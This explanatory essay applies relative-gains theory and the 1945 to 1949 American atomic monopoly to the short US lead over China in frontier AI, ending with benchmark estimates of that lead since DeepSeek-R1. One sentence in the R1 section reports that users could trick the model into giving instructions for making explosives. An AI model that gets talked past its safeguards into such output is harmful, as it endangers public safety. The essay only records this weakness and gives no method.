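# Short-lived AI leads and competition between states over relative gains

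## Why states care who gains more, and why the length of a lead matters

In international relations theory, the relative-gains problem arises when two states would both gain from an agreement but one refuses it because the other would gain more. Scholars developed the idea in the 1980s and 1990s with trade, arms control and alliances in mind. It has come up again in debates about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time, because companies in the United States and China build most of these systems and both governments consider AI a source of national power.

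By most counts, American companies lead Chinese ones in frontier AI by only months, but people disagree about what follows from this. Some think such a brief lead cannot harm a rival much, so states have little reason to refuse useful agreements because of it. Others think a brief lead makes everyone hurry, or tempts the state behind to sabotage or attack, or could become permanent if AI systems take over the work of improving AI. This section begins with why a state would mind a partner gaining more than it does, which helps explain the disagreement.

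A state's *absolute gain* from a deal is what it gets from the deal. Its *relative gain* is how much more or less it gets than its rival. If a deal gives one state 10 and the other 14, both have an absolute gain, but the first has a relative loss of 4. The article *If You Want to Prosper Accept Decline* (1996) notes that absolute gains can in theory be measured objectively, while relative gains are harder to assess. A state that worries about relative gains has to estimate its rival's gain as well as its own, and then guess what the rival will do with the difference.

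### Grieco's claim

Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) set out the version of the realist position that later writers argue with. Realists hold that international politics is anarchic, meaning only that no authority stands above states to enforce their promises or protect them from one another. Grieco's opponents, the liberal institutionalists, agreed, but they thought the main trouble with anarchy was that it made cheating easy, and that international institutions could make cheating harder. Grieco answered that a state may have reason to stay out of an agreement even if it trusts its partner to keep every clause, because the partner may come out stronger and nobody can guarantee how it will use that strength.

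He called states "defensive positionalists". On this account, a state mainly wants to stop others from improving their capabilities relative to its own. It will decline a deal, leave it or sharply limit its part in it if it believes its partners are gaining more, even when its own absolute gain is large. Teaching material from the Open University applies the idea to the United States and China, saying that each might give up some economic growth for the sake of its relative position, or forgo gains from trade for fear that the other would grow stronger in security.

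Grieco also wrote the idea as a formula. If a state's own payoff is $V$ and its partner's is $W$, then the state's utility is

$$U = V - k(W - V)$$

where $k$ is the state's sensitivity to gaps in payoffs. He held that $k$ is always above zero, even between allies, though lower between allies than between adversaries, and higher where a gain converts easily into power.

Grieco's formula is less strict than his verbal rule. *Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout, 1992) gives the example of a deal in which one state gains 25 and its partner gains 60. Under the verbal rule, the first state refuses because its partner gains 35 more. But with $k$ at 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is above zero, so the state accepts. Under the formula, states accept many lopsided deals for any $k$ of 1 or less.

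Lieshout's other, more serious objection is that Grieco compares the two partners' payoffs with each other and leaves out what each state would have without the deal. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more from it, because the alternative is worse. A state will also turn down a deal that favours it over its partner if it prefers the present arrangement. This objection seems plainly right, and it matters most where having no agreement is itself dangerous.

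### Powell's reply, and a worked deal

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, looked for the source of Grieco's $k$ in the constraints that states face. Most earlier writers had attributed the difference between realists and institutionalists to different assumptions about what states want. The states in Powell's game-theoretic model care only about their own payoffs over the whole course of play, but one state may be able to use a gain from a deal to attack the other later. If the expected losses from fighting are small enough to make an attack worthwhile, the state that would fall behind refuses unequal deals, and cooperation fails. If those losses are too large, states with the same preferences cooperate.

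The political scientist Steven Miller, in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2025), draws an analogy with firms. Economists assume that firms maximise profit under both perfect competition and monopoly. Firms behave differently in the two cases because the markets differ, so economists do not need to assume that monopolists have unusual preferences. On this reading, a theory should explain how much a state worries about relative gains instead of assuming it. Powell (1994), in *Anarchy in international relations theory*, granted that one could read Grieco's formula as shorthand for a fuller model of this kind, but disputed the claim that every state's utility must contain a separate term for relative gains.

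Suppose a deal pays state A 10 and state B 14, and the two will later contest a territory worth 100 to each. B can spend its extra income on schools and hospitals or on weapons, as Game Theory 101's *The Relative Gains Problem* describes for trade. If B chooses weapons, and each point of the gap in payoffs raises its chance of winning the contest by one percentage point, the gap of 4 raises that chance by four points. A then expects to lose 4 per cent of 100, which is 4. It still nets 6, so it accepts the deal even though B gains more. If each point of the gap instead adds three percentage points, A expects to lose 12, which is more than the deal pays, so it refuses.

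A's tastes are the same in both cases. All that changed is how much good a gap does B in a fight. In general, if $S$ is the stake and $m$ the change in B's odds for each point of the gap, then A's net return is

$$V - mS(W - V)$$

which is Grieco's formula with $k = mS$. In the example $k$ is 1 when A accepts and 3 when it refuses, and A is indifferent at 2.5. Read this way, $k$ measures how useful the gap is to B, and contrary to what Grieco thought, it can be zero.

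B's lead gains it nothing at A's expense if the gap has closed before the contest takes place, because B then fights at the old odds. The lead also gains B nothing if fighting costs too much to be worth trying. Suppose that A and B already share a disputed territory worth 100 in proportion to their odds of winning it. If the lead then raises B's odds by twelve points, B can expect to gain 12 by force. If a war would cost B 15, B has no reason to start one, and A has no reason to give way when B threatens one. Powell (1996) argued more generally that when the existing division of benefits is close to the distribution of power, the gains from using force are too small to cover the costs of fighting.

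So Powell supports a narrower realist claim, that a state has reason to refuse a deal because its rival would gain more if the rival could use that advantage against it, above all by force, and would accept the losses involved. How long the gap lasts and how heavy the losses of a war would be matter as much as the size of the gap.

### Two rivals or many

The invented deal involves only two states, A and B. Duncan Snidal argued in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that worry about relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but loses much of its force once there are more than two. Adding a third state, C, shows why. If A signs with B, it ends up 4 behind B and 10 ahead of C. If A refuses and B signs with C on the same terms, A gains nothing and is behind both, so even a government that cares only about its rank has a reason to sign.

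Snidal also found that the pursuit of relative gains has much smaller consequences when the states' absolute payoffs do not already form a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, yet both would do better if neither cheated than if both did.

In *Trading with the Enemy*, Liberman (1996) examined Britain's trade with Germany before the First World War and American trade with Japan before the Second, and concluded that relative economic gains matter little when there are several great powers. Alliances are then fluid, so a state can seldom make itself safer by cutting trade with one rival. Relative gains from trade also tend to be small between the countries that threaten each other most, and an economic quarrel may turn a possible enemy into an actual one. Liberman also argued that earlier studies had overstated the evidence for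 realism by counting policies meant to protect a country's prosperity as if they were motivated by security.

Both pairs of countries Liberman studied later went to war, Britain and Germany in 1914 and the United States and Japan in 1941. His cases are good evidence of how governments behaved, but they don't show whether the governments were wise. He also expected that security fears over relative gains would not hinder economic cooperation after the Cold War. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China on national-security grounds, which is hard to reconcile with that forecast. The restrictions fit better with Snidal's argument that relative gains matter most between two rivals, if AI now has only two serious competitors.

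### Gains that feed later bargaining power

The invented contest happens once, but real rivals keep dealing with each other, and a gain in one round may improve a state's position in the next. John Matthews put this condition in the subtitle of his 1996 article *Current Gains and Future Outcomes*, "when cumulative relative gains matter". States have much less to fear from relative gains that do not build on one another.

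Repetition usually helps cooperation. In Miller's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player loses 1 per round if both cooperate and 5 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater loses nothing and the other loses 10. Over three rounds, each player loses 3 if both always cooperate and 15 if both always cheat, so the threat "if you cheat, I will" can keep both cooperating. Fearon (1998) gives the example of spy satellites in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*. Neither side shoots down the other's satellites, because the other could reply in kind.

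The threat of retaliation works only while the injured side can still carry it out. Miller points out that if one player can eliminate the other, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Fearon builds his account of relative gains on this weakness. If an agreement changes future bargaining power, the state that falls behind may no longer be able to retaliate effectively. The obstacle to agreement is a *commitment problem*, in which a state that will soon be stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength. Fearon argues that relative gains can block a mutually beneficial deal only if the states cannot bind themselves not to use those gains later to extract more.

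The states must also be unable to divide the gains in a way that preserves the balance between them. In the invented deal, the two payoffs add up to 24. If B can give 2 to A, each has 12, the gap is gone, and A has no reason to refuse at any value of $k$. Fearon remarks that proponents of the relative-gains argument have not explained when such a division would be impossible. Grieco answered that states do sometimes receive unequal gains, which is true but does not explain why they could not have evened them out. Fearon offers two explanations. The states may fail to agree on the terms of the division, in which case the relative-gains problem rests on an ordinary bargaining problem. Or they may be risk-averse and unsure how the gains will turn out, and so prefer the status quo to any split they can specify.

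Fearon also argues that states have more to gain by holding out for better terms when they expect an agreement to govern their relations for a long time, so they may hold out for years. Agreements on issues of the day, which nobody expects to last, tend to come quickly. He admits that the claim is hard to test, because governments differ in too many ways that affect their patience.

His earlier paper shows what becomes of a small edge over many rounds. In Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, two states divide a territory again and again. In each round state 1 proposes a division and state 2 accepts it or goes to war. State 1 wins a war with probability $p(x_{t-1})$, where $x_{t-1}$ is the share of the territory that it held in the round before. The winner takes everything from then on. State 2 pays a cost $c_2$ for fighting and counts a payoff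 one round away at a fraction $\delta$ of a payoff today. State 1 then demands the share $x_t$ that leaves state 2 just willing to accept:

$$\frac{1-p(x_{t-1})}{1-\delta} - c_2 = u_2(1-x_t) + \delta\left(\frac{1-p(x_t)}{1-\delta} - c_2\right)$$

The left side is what state 2 can expect from fighting now. The right side is what it can expect from one round of holding the territory it has left, followed by the option to fight in the next round at the new odds. As long as $p$ changes smoothly, some demand always balances the two sides, so the territory changes hands in small slices and no war breaks out.

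Where the slicing ends depends on how strongly territory affects the odds of winning. If extra territory helps only a little, almost any starting point leads to a stable division, a rough balance of power. If it helps a lot, even a tiny departure from balance ends with the initially weaker state completely or almost completely eliminated. In the equation, when state 2 is risk-neutral, the dividing line is where one percentage point of territory adds one percentage point to the odds. For example, if $\delta$ is 0.9 and each point of territory adds two points to the odds, a one-point departure from balance grows to about 2.8 points in twenty rounds. If each point of territory adds only half a point, the same departure shrinks to about 0.15 points.

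War can occur in the model when $p$ jumps. Fearon's example is a river or a mountain range. A state that gets across gains a sudden military advantage, so its opponent, foreseeing the demands that would follow, may prefer to fight rather than give up the crossing. A technology that gave its first owner such a jump would create the same problem. In this case, a gap also need not close by itself.

### How a brief lead can matter

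In AI, the *leader* is the state whose developers have the most capable systems, and the *follower* is the state behind it. The *lead*, or lag, is the number of months since the leader had the capabilities the follower has now. If the leader's best model reached some level in January and the follower's reaches it in September, the lead in September is eight months. A *capability gap* is the difference in ability or test score between two systems on the same date. Ten points on a test might represent two months of progress or a year, so converting a gap into a lead requires knowing how fast scores rise. *Catch-up time* is the number of months the follower would need to match the leader's current capabilities. A follower with few chips might need twelve months to make progress that took the leader eight, while one that can copy the leader might need four.

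Copying is one form of *diffusion*, the spread of a capability from the leader to others. Diffusion also happens through publication, theft and imitation. The word also describes the spread of a technology through an economy or an army, which can happen at a very different speed. A follower may match the leader's model within months and still take years to use the capability in its armed forces.

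Either the leader or the follower can be in A's position in the invented deal. A freeze at present levels preserves the leader's advantage, so the follower may refuse it. A pause that binds the leader while the follower catches up gives the follower the larger gain, so the leader may refuse it.

Suppose that B's gap of 4 shrinks by half a point a month, disappearing after eight months, and that each point adds three percentage points to B's odds, as before. If the contest comes at once, A expects to lose 12 and refuses the deal. If it comes in the fourth month, the gap is 2 and the expected loss is 6, so A accepts and comes out 4 ahead. A breaks even if the contest comes after about six weeks. A can therefore tolerate a temporary gap that would rule out the deal if it were permanent, provided no contest is near. To show that a brief lead still matters, one would have to dispute one of three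 parts of this calculation.

The short life of a lead doesn't reassure A if B, the leader, can choose when to fight or threaten, because B will choose the first month. B then has a reason to hurry if using the lead would benefit it at all, which depends on Powell's condition about the cost of fighting. A may reason the same way and consider striking first. A state launches a *preemptive* attack because an attack on itself seems imminent, and a *preventive* attack because the balance of power is about to worsen for it.

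It also matters what B does with its eight-month lead. *Conversion* means turning a temporary lead into an advantage that remains after the lead has closed. B might use better AI to break into A's military networks, build a weapon that A cannot soon match, or sign up allies who then depend on its systems. If the result permanently raises B's chance of winning by 12 percentage points, A expects to lose 12 whether the contest comes in the fourth month or the fortieth. Territory in Fearon's model is this kind of asset.

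The gap may also grow. In the mild case, where each point of the gap adds one percentage point, A was happy to sign. But if the gap widens by 10 per cent a month, it goes from 4 to 10.4 after ten months. A's expected loss then exceeds the 10 that the deal pays, so A should have refused at the start. For AI, the proposed mechanism is a *software intelligence explosion*, a rapid acceleration in which AI systems improve AI software without needing more chips, so the state with the better systems also does its research faster. People fear that this could give a state a *decisive strategic advantage*, a superiority so large that it could stop all rivals from ever catching up. Whether a lead of a few months would grow in this way or fade depends on how much being ahead speeds up research, which cannot be inferred from the length of the lead.

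## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for just over four years, from its first test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. American leaders expected the Soviet Union to build a bomb eventually, but they disagreed about when. They also disagreed about whether to give the weapon up under international control, press for concessions while they had it, or attack before the lead ran out.

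### How long officials expected the lead to last

American forecasts of how long the monopoly would last ranged from three years to twenty. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, told the Secretary of War in September 1944 that any country with good scientific and technical resources could catch up in three or four years. They reasoned from the physics, which was not secret. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union would need about twenty years because he believed its industry was backward and it lacked uranium.

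In June 1945 a group of Manhattan Project scientists led by the physicist James Franck estimated that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the existing American head start. They might need eight or ten to draw level if the United States kept working hard, because it would advance further in the meantime.

The shorter forecasts for a first Soviet bomb proved right, partly because of espionage. The physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed details of the American plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test, the Central Intelligence Agency still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. President Truman announced the test three days later, after American aircraft had collected the fallout.

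### Few bombs and few bombers

The American arsenal was tiny for most of the four years. The official totals come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives a higher total for every year.

| Year | Bombs, Department of Energy | Bombs, Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
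| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

The official figures are more trustworthy because they come from the government's own records. In both series, the United States added more than half of its 1949 stockpile in the last year of the monopoly. It built only four bombs in 1947.

Even these totals overstate what the country could have used. In early 1947 it probably had parts for about seven bombs, none of them fully assembled. Strategic Air Command, the part of the Air Force that would have dropped them, had 22 bombers able to carry an atomic bomb that year, according to Jacob Battle. It had no access to the bombs, which the civilian Atomic Energy Commission held. By late 1948, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, the command had about 60 modified bombers. Their crews would have needed five or six days just to prepare, collect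 the bombs from a Commission site and fly to a forward base.

In September 1945, the Army Air Forces asked for at least 123 bombs and ideally 466, when there was material on hand for one or two, as the historian Alex Wellerstein recounts on his blog Restricted Data. Groves (1945), in *Atomic Bomb Production*, replied that the number was excessive. Secrecy then kept most planners from learning how few bombs existed. In *The Early War Plans* (2012), from Air & Space Forces Magazine, the retired Air Force pilot Phillip Meilinger describes a joint plan of 1946 that called for 196 bombs on 20 Soviet cities, when the country had nine. Congress did not know the number either. Senator Brien McMahon, the main drafter of the law that set up the Atomic Energy Commission, asked in a 1949 speech whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear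 Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) reprints his complaint that only the commissioners, senior officers and a few others could answer.

The plans also assumed that the Soviet army would overrun most of continental Europe. One of them, Pincher, assumed that 17 Western divisions would face 113 Soviet divisions and 84 from Soviet satellites. Trojan, the plan in force in early 1949, called for dropping 133 bombs on 70 industrial centres, starting on the ninth day of the war. Rocky Flats Facts' *America's Plans for War Against the Soviet Union, 1945-1950* gives 147 bombs for the same plan. Either figure is more than twice the number of bombs the United States had at the end of 1948.

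In May 1949 a committee of Air Force, Army and Navy officers estimated that Trojan's opening attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, kill as many as 2.7 million people and injure or otherwise harm another 4 million. In *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, Harmon, Rice and colleagues did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender, and thought it would make most Soviet citizens more willing to fight. They also thought it would not seriously impair the Soviet army's ability to advance quickly into Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, though fuel shortages would slow the army later. These estimates assumed that every bomb reached its target, because the committee's instructions left the chances of delivery to another study. A later study of Trojan's successor, Offtackle, estimated that a third of the strike force would be lost and found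 that the Air Force could not carry out the whole bombing programme.

The committee still valued the bomb highly, as the only means of rapidly doing serious damage to Soviet war industry. But these estimates show that the American lead did little to get the United States what it wanted. A war would have devastated Soviet cities, but the planners themselves expected to lose Western Europe, at least for a time.

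### The Baruch Plan and the order of concessions

In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, and a board of advisers under David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, published a plan for international control of atomic energy. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, wrote much of it. The plan, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, treated the American advantage as temporary. The advisers doubted that inspectors alone could police a promise not to build bombs, since the same uranium and plants serve both power and weapons. They proposed an international authority that would own or control uranium mining and every dangerous plant, and license safer work to national governments. The authority would spread its plants among countries so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would have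 warning and plants of their own.

The report did not specify when the United States would stop making bombs. It said only that production had to stop at some stage and that Washington would hand over its knowledge in steps.

Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by Truman, presented the American proposal to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He kept the international authority and added swift, certain punishment for violators, which the five permanent members of the Security Council, including the Soviet Union, could not veto. States would first agree on the system of control and bring it into effective operation. Then the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its stock and hand over its full knowledge.

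Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the reverse. A treaty would ban atomic weapons, and every state would destroy its stock within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each government would pass its own laws to punish violations, and the veto would stay.

Each side proposed an order of steps that put the risk on the other. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would open its territory to foreign surveyors and stop its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. If Washington then found the system inadequate and kept its weapons, the Soviet Union would have lost time and revealed the locations of mines and plants that American bombers could target. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. The United States would still know how to make more, so the two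 risks were not equal, but it would have given up the only weapons it thought could offset the Soviet army.

This was a commitment problem that neither side could solve. The Soviet government had other reasons to refuse. It expected the United States and its friends to hold a majority in the authority, which would have owned plants on Soviet soil, and it feared spying. Fearon quotes the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev later telling an American negotiator that an inspector could no more ignore secrets than a mouse could ignore cheese. American conduct in the summer of 1946 did little to reassure Moscow. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific in July, and in August Truman signed McMahon's law, which forbade sharing atomic information even with Britain.

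The UN commission approved the American plan at the end of December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then went to the Security Council, where it faced a Soviet veto. A few days before the vote, the first Soviet reactor had started up in Moscow. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan, and he would probably have refused any plan that stopped the programme before it produced a bomb. A follower that expects to catch up in a few years loses less by waiting than one that expects to stay behind. The forecast by Groves, who sat on Acheson's committee, gave the Americans less reason to hurry to offer better terms.

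### Holding out for better terms

Fearon's point that states hold out longer over agreements they expect to last comes from a formal model. Two states first bargain over which of two deals to adopt and then have to keep to it. Deal $x$ favors state 1 and deal $y$ favors state 2. Until one gives way, the states bear yearly costs $c_1$ and $c_2$ from having no agreement. Both discount the future at a rate $r$, so a low $r$ means they care a lot about later years.

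Once the states have a deal, the threat of retaliation deters cheating better when $r$ is low and detection is quick. A lopsided deal is harder to keep than an even one, since the side with the worse share has more to gain by breaking it.

A low $r$ also prolongs the bargaining. In the equilibria where delay is possible, if neither side gives way at once, the average wait is

$$t = \frac{x-y}{r\,[1 + c_1 + c_2 - (x-y)]}$$

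In Fearon's example, $x$ is 1, $y$ is 0 and each side's yearly cost of waiting is 5. The average wait is one year at a discount rate of 10 per cent and five years at 2 per cent, because the prize for winning the argument is worth five times as much at the lower rate while the yearly cost stays the same.

These results depend on there being only two possible deals. If the states can offer any compromise, and each knows the other's costs, many bargaining models predict immediate agreement. Long delays can return when each side is unsure how badly the other needs an agreement, because each can then show strength by holding out.

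Fearon's main historical example is the nuclear arms race of the 1950s and 1960s. The American and Soviet governments expected to face each other for a long time, which on the usual theory should have favoured cooperation. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista had concluded that most American officials preferred an unrestrained arms race to any conceivable agreement. Fearon thinks they were holding out for better terms. He cites a June 1955 memo in which the Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up the bargaining power this gave it for little in return. The memo is good evidence of Dulles's own thinking, though Fearon presents the case only as a sketch.

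He also grants that checking compliance was a real obstacle before satellites. The partial test ban of 1963 was easier to agree on because either side could detect the other's atmospheric tests and resume its own. Talks on limiting missiles became practical once satellites could count them.

Fearon's model fits 1946 only in part. As in the model's bargaining phase, each side pressed for the order of concessions that favoured it, and both expected any agreement to last. But neither could have been confident of detecting a secret bomb project, and Fearon expects states in that position not to bargain very seriously, since no deal would hold. His model also keeps the costs of waiting constant, whereas the Soviet cost of having no agreement fell during the monopoly as the Soviet bomb came nearer. American terms that Moscow would not accept in 1946 were therefore even less attractive in 1948.

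### The argument for striking first

Some people in the United States and Britain wanted to use the lead before it disappeared. In a memorandum of January 1946, Groves wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control. General George Kenney, the first head of Strategic Air Command, wrote to the Air Force chief of staff that the United States should reconsider its attitude to what people wrongly called preventive war, because it was already at war.

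Kenney's successor, Curtis LeMay, told a conference of commanders that he was not proposing to attack Russia the next day. He compared the choice to facing a man with a baseball bat, and preferred to start swinging when the other man did. LeMay was arguing for preemption, while Kenney had argued for preventive war in his letter, although he objected to the word. The same distinction matters for current proposals to sabotage a rival's AI projects.

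Calls for preventive war grew louder after the Soviet test. In August 1950 the Navy Secretary, Francis Matthews, said publicly that Americans should be willing to start a war to secure peace, and the administration disowned the speech. The Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to. In September Truman told the country that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

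Moral revulsion was one reason for the refusal, and probably a sincere one. The military case for an attack was also weak. NSC-68, a 1950 strategy paper for Truman, argued that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans, would not make the Soviet Union surrender, and would leave Soviet forces able to dominate most of Eurasia. This is close to what Harmon and colleagues had found, and it matches Powell's condition that a state gains nothing from an advantage if its losses from using it are too high. Three years later Eisenhower gave the same reason more bluntly, saying there weren't "enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets".

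Official forecasts also weakened the case for attacking before the Soviet Union had a bomb, because in 1948 and 1949 they put the first Soviet bomb several years away. The United States believed it had plenty of time while its own stockpile was small, and by the time it had enough bombs for a plan like Trojan, the Soviet Union had already tested one.

### What the monopoly won

The monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from taking control of Eastern Europe. Communists consolidated their hold on Poland, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria in these years, and took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. US Secretary of State James Byrnes had hoped the bomb would make Soviet negotiators more flexible, but the first conference of foreign ministers after Hiroshima ended without agreement. Soviet troops already occupied much of the region, and the United States would have had to start a war to remove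 them.

The Berlin blockade looks like better evidence that the monopoly gave the United States leverage. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the land routes to the city's western sectors, and Truman sent about 60 B-29 bombers to Britain, none of which could carry an atomic bomb. The Western powers supplied the city by air for almost a year, Soviet forces did not shoot the aircraft down, and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. But the airlift, rather than the bombers, kept the city going, and Stalin had reasons to avoid a war with the United States even if it had not had the bomb, since the Second World War had ruined much of his country.

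Historians disagree about how much the monopoly influenced events. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, argued in *Danger and Survival* (1988) that it brought the United States little diplomatic benefit. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), concluded that it probably made the Soviet Union more cautious about using force but less willing to compromise, because Stalin feared looking weak. Marc Trachtenberg sees a larger effect in *A Constructed Peace* (1999), arguing that the monopoly allowed Western governments to risk a confrontation by building a West German state, and that American policy became more cautious for a time after the Soviet test.

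Trachtenberg's claim bears most directly on whether a state can turn a short-lived lead into a lasting gain. The North Atlantic alliance and West Germany both date from the spring of 1949, and both outlasted the monopoly by decades. If the bomb made them possible, the United States turned a four-year lead into a lasting gain without dropping another bomb. But economic aid and fear of Soviet intentions might have produced both anyway. Holloway's account seems to fit more of the evidence, since the bomb helped the West hold and organise what it already had but did not push Soviet forces back.

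Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, similarly argues that the United States could never exploit its superiority from later advances, which ranged from the hydrogen bomb to more accurate missiles. The Soviet Union eventually matched each of them.

### How the case differs from AI

The American atomic monopoly lasted four years. In that time the United States proposed a treaty, failed to win agreement to it at the United Nations, helped found NATO and rebuilt a neglected bomber force. A government with an eight-month lead in AI could hardly complete one of these in that time.

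The end of the atomic monopoly was also unmistakable, because a bomb either explodes or doesn't, and an explosion leaves fallout that other countries can collect. AI has no comparable event to show that a follower has caught up. The follower may match the leader on one test and trail on another, so the two governments may disagree about who is ahead. A treaty that took effect when the follower caught up would therefore need an agreed measure of catching up.

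Production was slow as well. The United States knew how to make a bomb, but it had only two in 1945 and thirteen in 1947, because each one needed scarce uranium or plutonium. It therefore had a usable arsenal only in the last year or so of its monopoly. The gap in numbers kept growing after the monopoly ended, and by 1950 the United States had 299 bombs and the Soviet Union only a handful. By contrast, an AI developer can run copies of a finished model on every suitable chip it has within days. The leader in AI could therefore use its advantage for most of the time the lead lasts, though its armed forces might still take years to learn how to use it.

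## DeepSeek-R1 and the measured US lead over China

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company based in Hangzhou, released DeepSeek-R1, a model that rivalled one of OpenAI's best and that anyone could download and run. Many Americans reacted as if the release were comparable to the Soviet atomic test of 1949. That test left no doubt that the American atomic monopoly was over, but the release of R1 did not settle how far ahead the United States was. Estimates since then run from a few weeks to a year and a half.

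### What DeepSeek built

R1 is a reasoning model, a language model that writes out its working at length before it answers. OpenAI had released the first models of this kind in September 2024 without publishing how it trained them. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) described DeepSeek's method in detail. The team started from DeepSeek-V3, a general model the company had released a month before R1. They gave it problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, had it try each one 16 times, and graded the attempts by computer. Training then made attempts like the above-average ones more likely and attempts like the others less likely. The team supplied no human examples of good reasoning.

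During training, the resulting model, R1-Zero, raised its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew longer as it learned to check and revise its own work, but they were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, the team started again with a few thousand readable examples, then ran two rounds of reinforcement learning and trained the model on selected good answers in between. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the same examination and 71.5 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions, while OpenAI's o1 had scored 79.2 and 75.7 per cent.

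R1 also could not use tools such as search engines or calculators. It was not much better than V3 at software engineering, because tests of that work take so long to run that the team had used few of them in training. Users could trick it into giving instructions for making explosives, and the team rated its built-in safeguards as moderate, about level with those of an OpenAI model from May 2024.

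R1 had caught up with o1, the model OpenAI was selling, but OpenAI had announced a stronger model, o3, a month before R1 came out. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, therefore put the best Chinese model a generation behind the best American one.

Two other claims shaped the reaction. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, DeepSeek claimed to have trained its model for just $6 million, when American companies were spending tens of millions. The figure covered only the final training run of V3 and left out research, staff and chip purchases. OpenAI claimed, without publishing evidence, that DeepSeek had *distilled* one of its models, meaning it had trained on that model's answers. Guo and colleagues wrote that V3 had learned from ordinary web pages, some of which contained many answers written by OpenAI's models,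 and that they had not added such answers on purpose. The dispute matters because a follower that learns from the leader's models can catch up more easily than it can overtake.

### Estimates of the lead since R1

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines dozens of tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 2023 to December 2025, it counts the months since the best American model last scored no higher than the best Chinese model released by that day, treating scores within one point as equal. The longest lag was 14 months, in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4. The shortest was four months, which is also the time between OpenAI's first reasoning models and R1, so R1 probably marks the narrowest point in the series.

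In April 2026 the US government's testing centre, CAISI, compared DeepSeek's V4 Pro with earlier American models on a suite of benchmarks. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares models' hacking skill. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. For each leading open-weight model, which anyone can download, it looked for a closed model, available only through its developer, that did about as well. It then counted the months between the two releases. AISI repeated the comparison on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

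The best open model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu, matched an American model four months older on the short tasks and one seven months older on the long attack. AISI treats the long attack as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. It had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so China seemed to be catching up in hacking. AISI compared open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones, but nearly all leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed, and Epoch AI found that the two gaps are similar. AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* used other people's data to put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months.

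Several well-known estimates of the US lead are personal judgments. PolitiFact's *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI* collects estimates from David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI; Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind; and Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment. Sheehan estimated how long a Chinese company takes to match the best new American model after its release. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia wants to sell chips in China, said that China was "nanoseconds" behind.

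Other sources report the gap in scores. Business Today cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, while ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cite Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of the news company. State-run China Daily also quotes Zhang Yaqin, founder of an AI institute at Tsinghua University, who puts the lag at one generation of models.

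The newest estimates of the US lead are longer. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* both date from the last weeks of 2026.

| Date | Source | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Sacks | 3 to 6 months |
| December 2025 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average since 2023 |
| January 2026 | Hassabis | 6 months |
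| January 2026 | Sheehan | 6 to 18 months |
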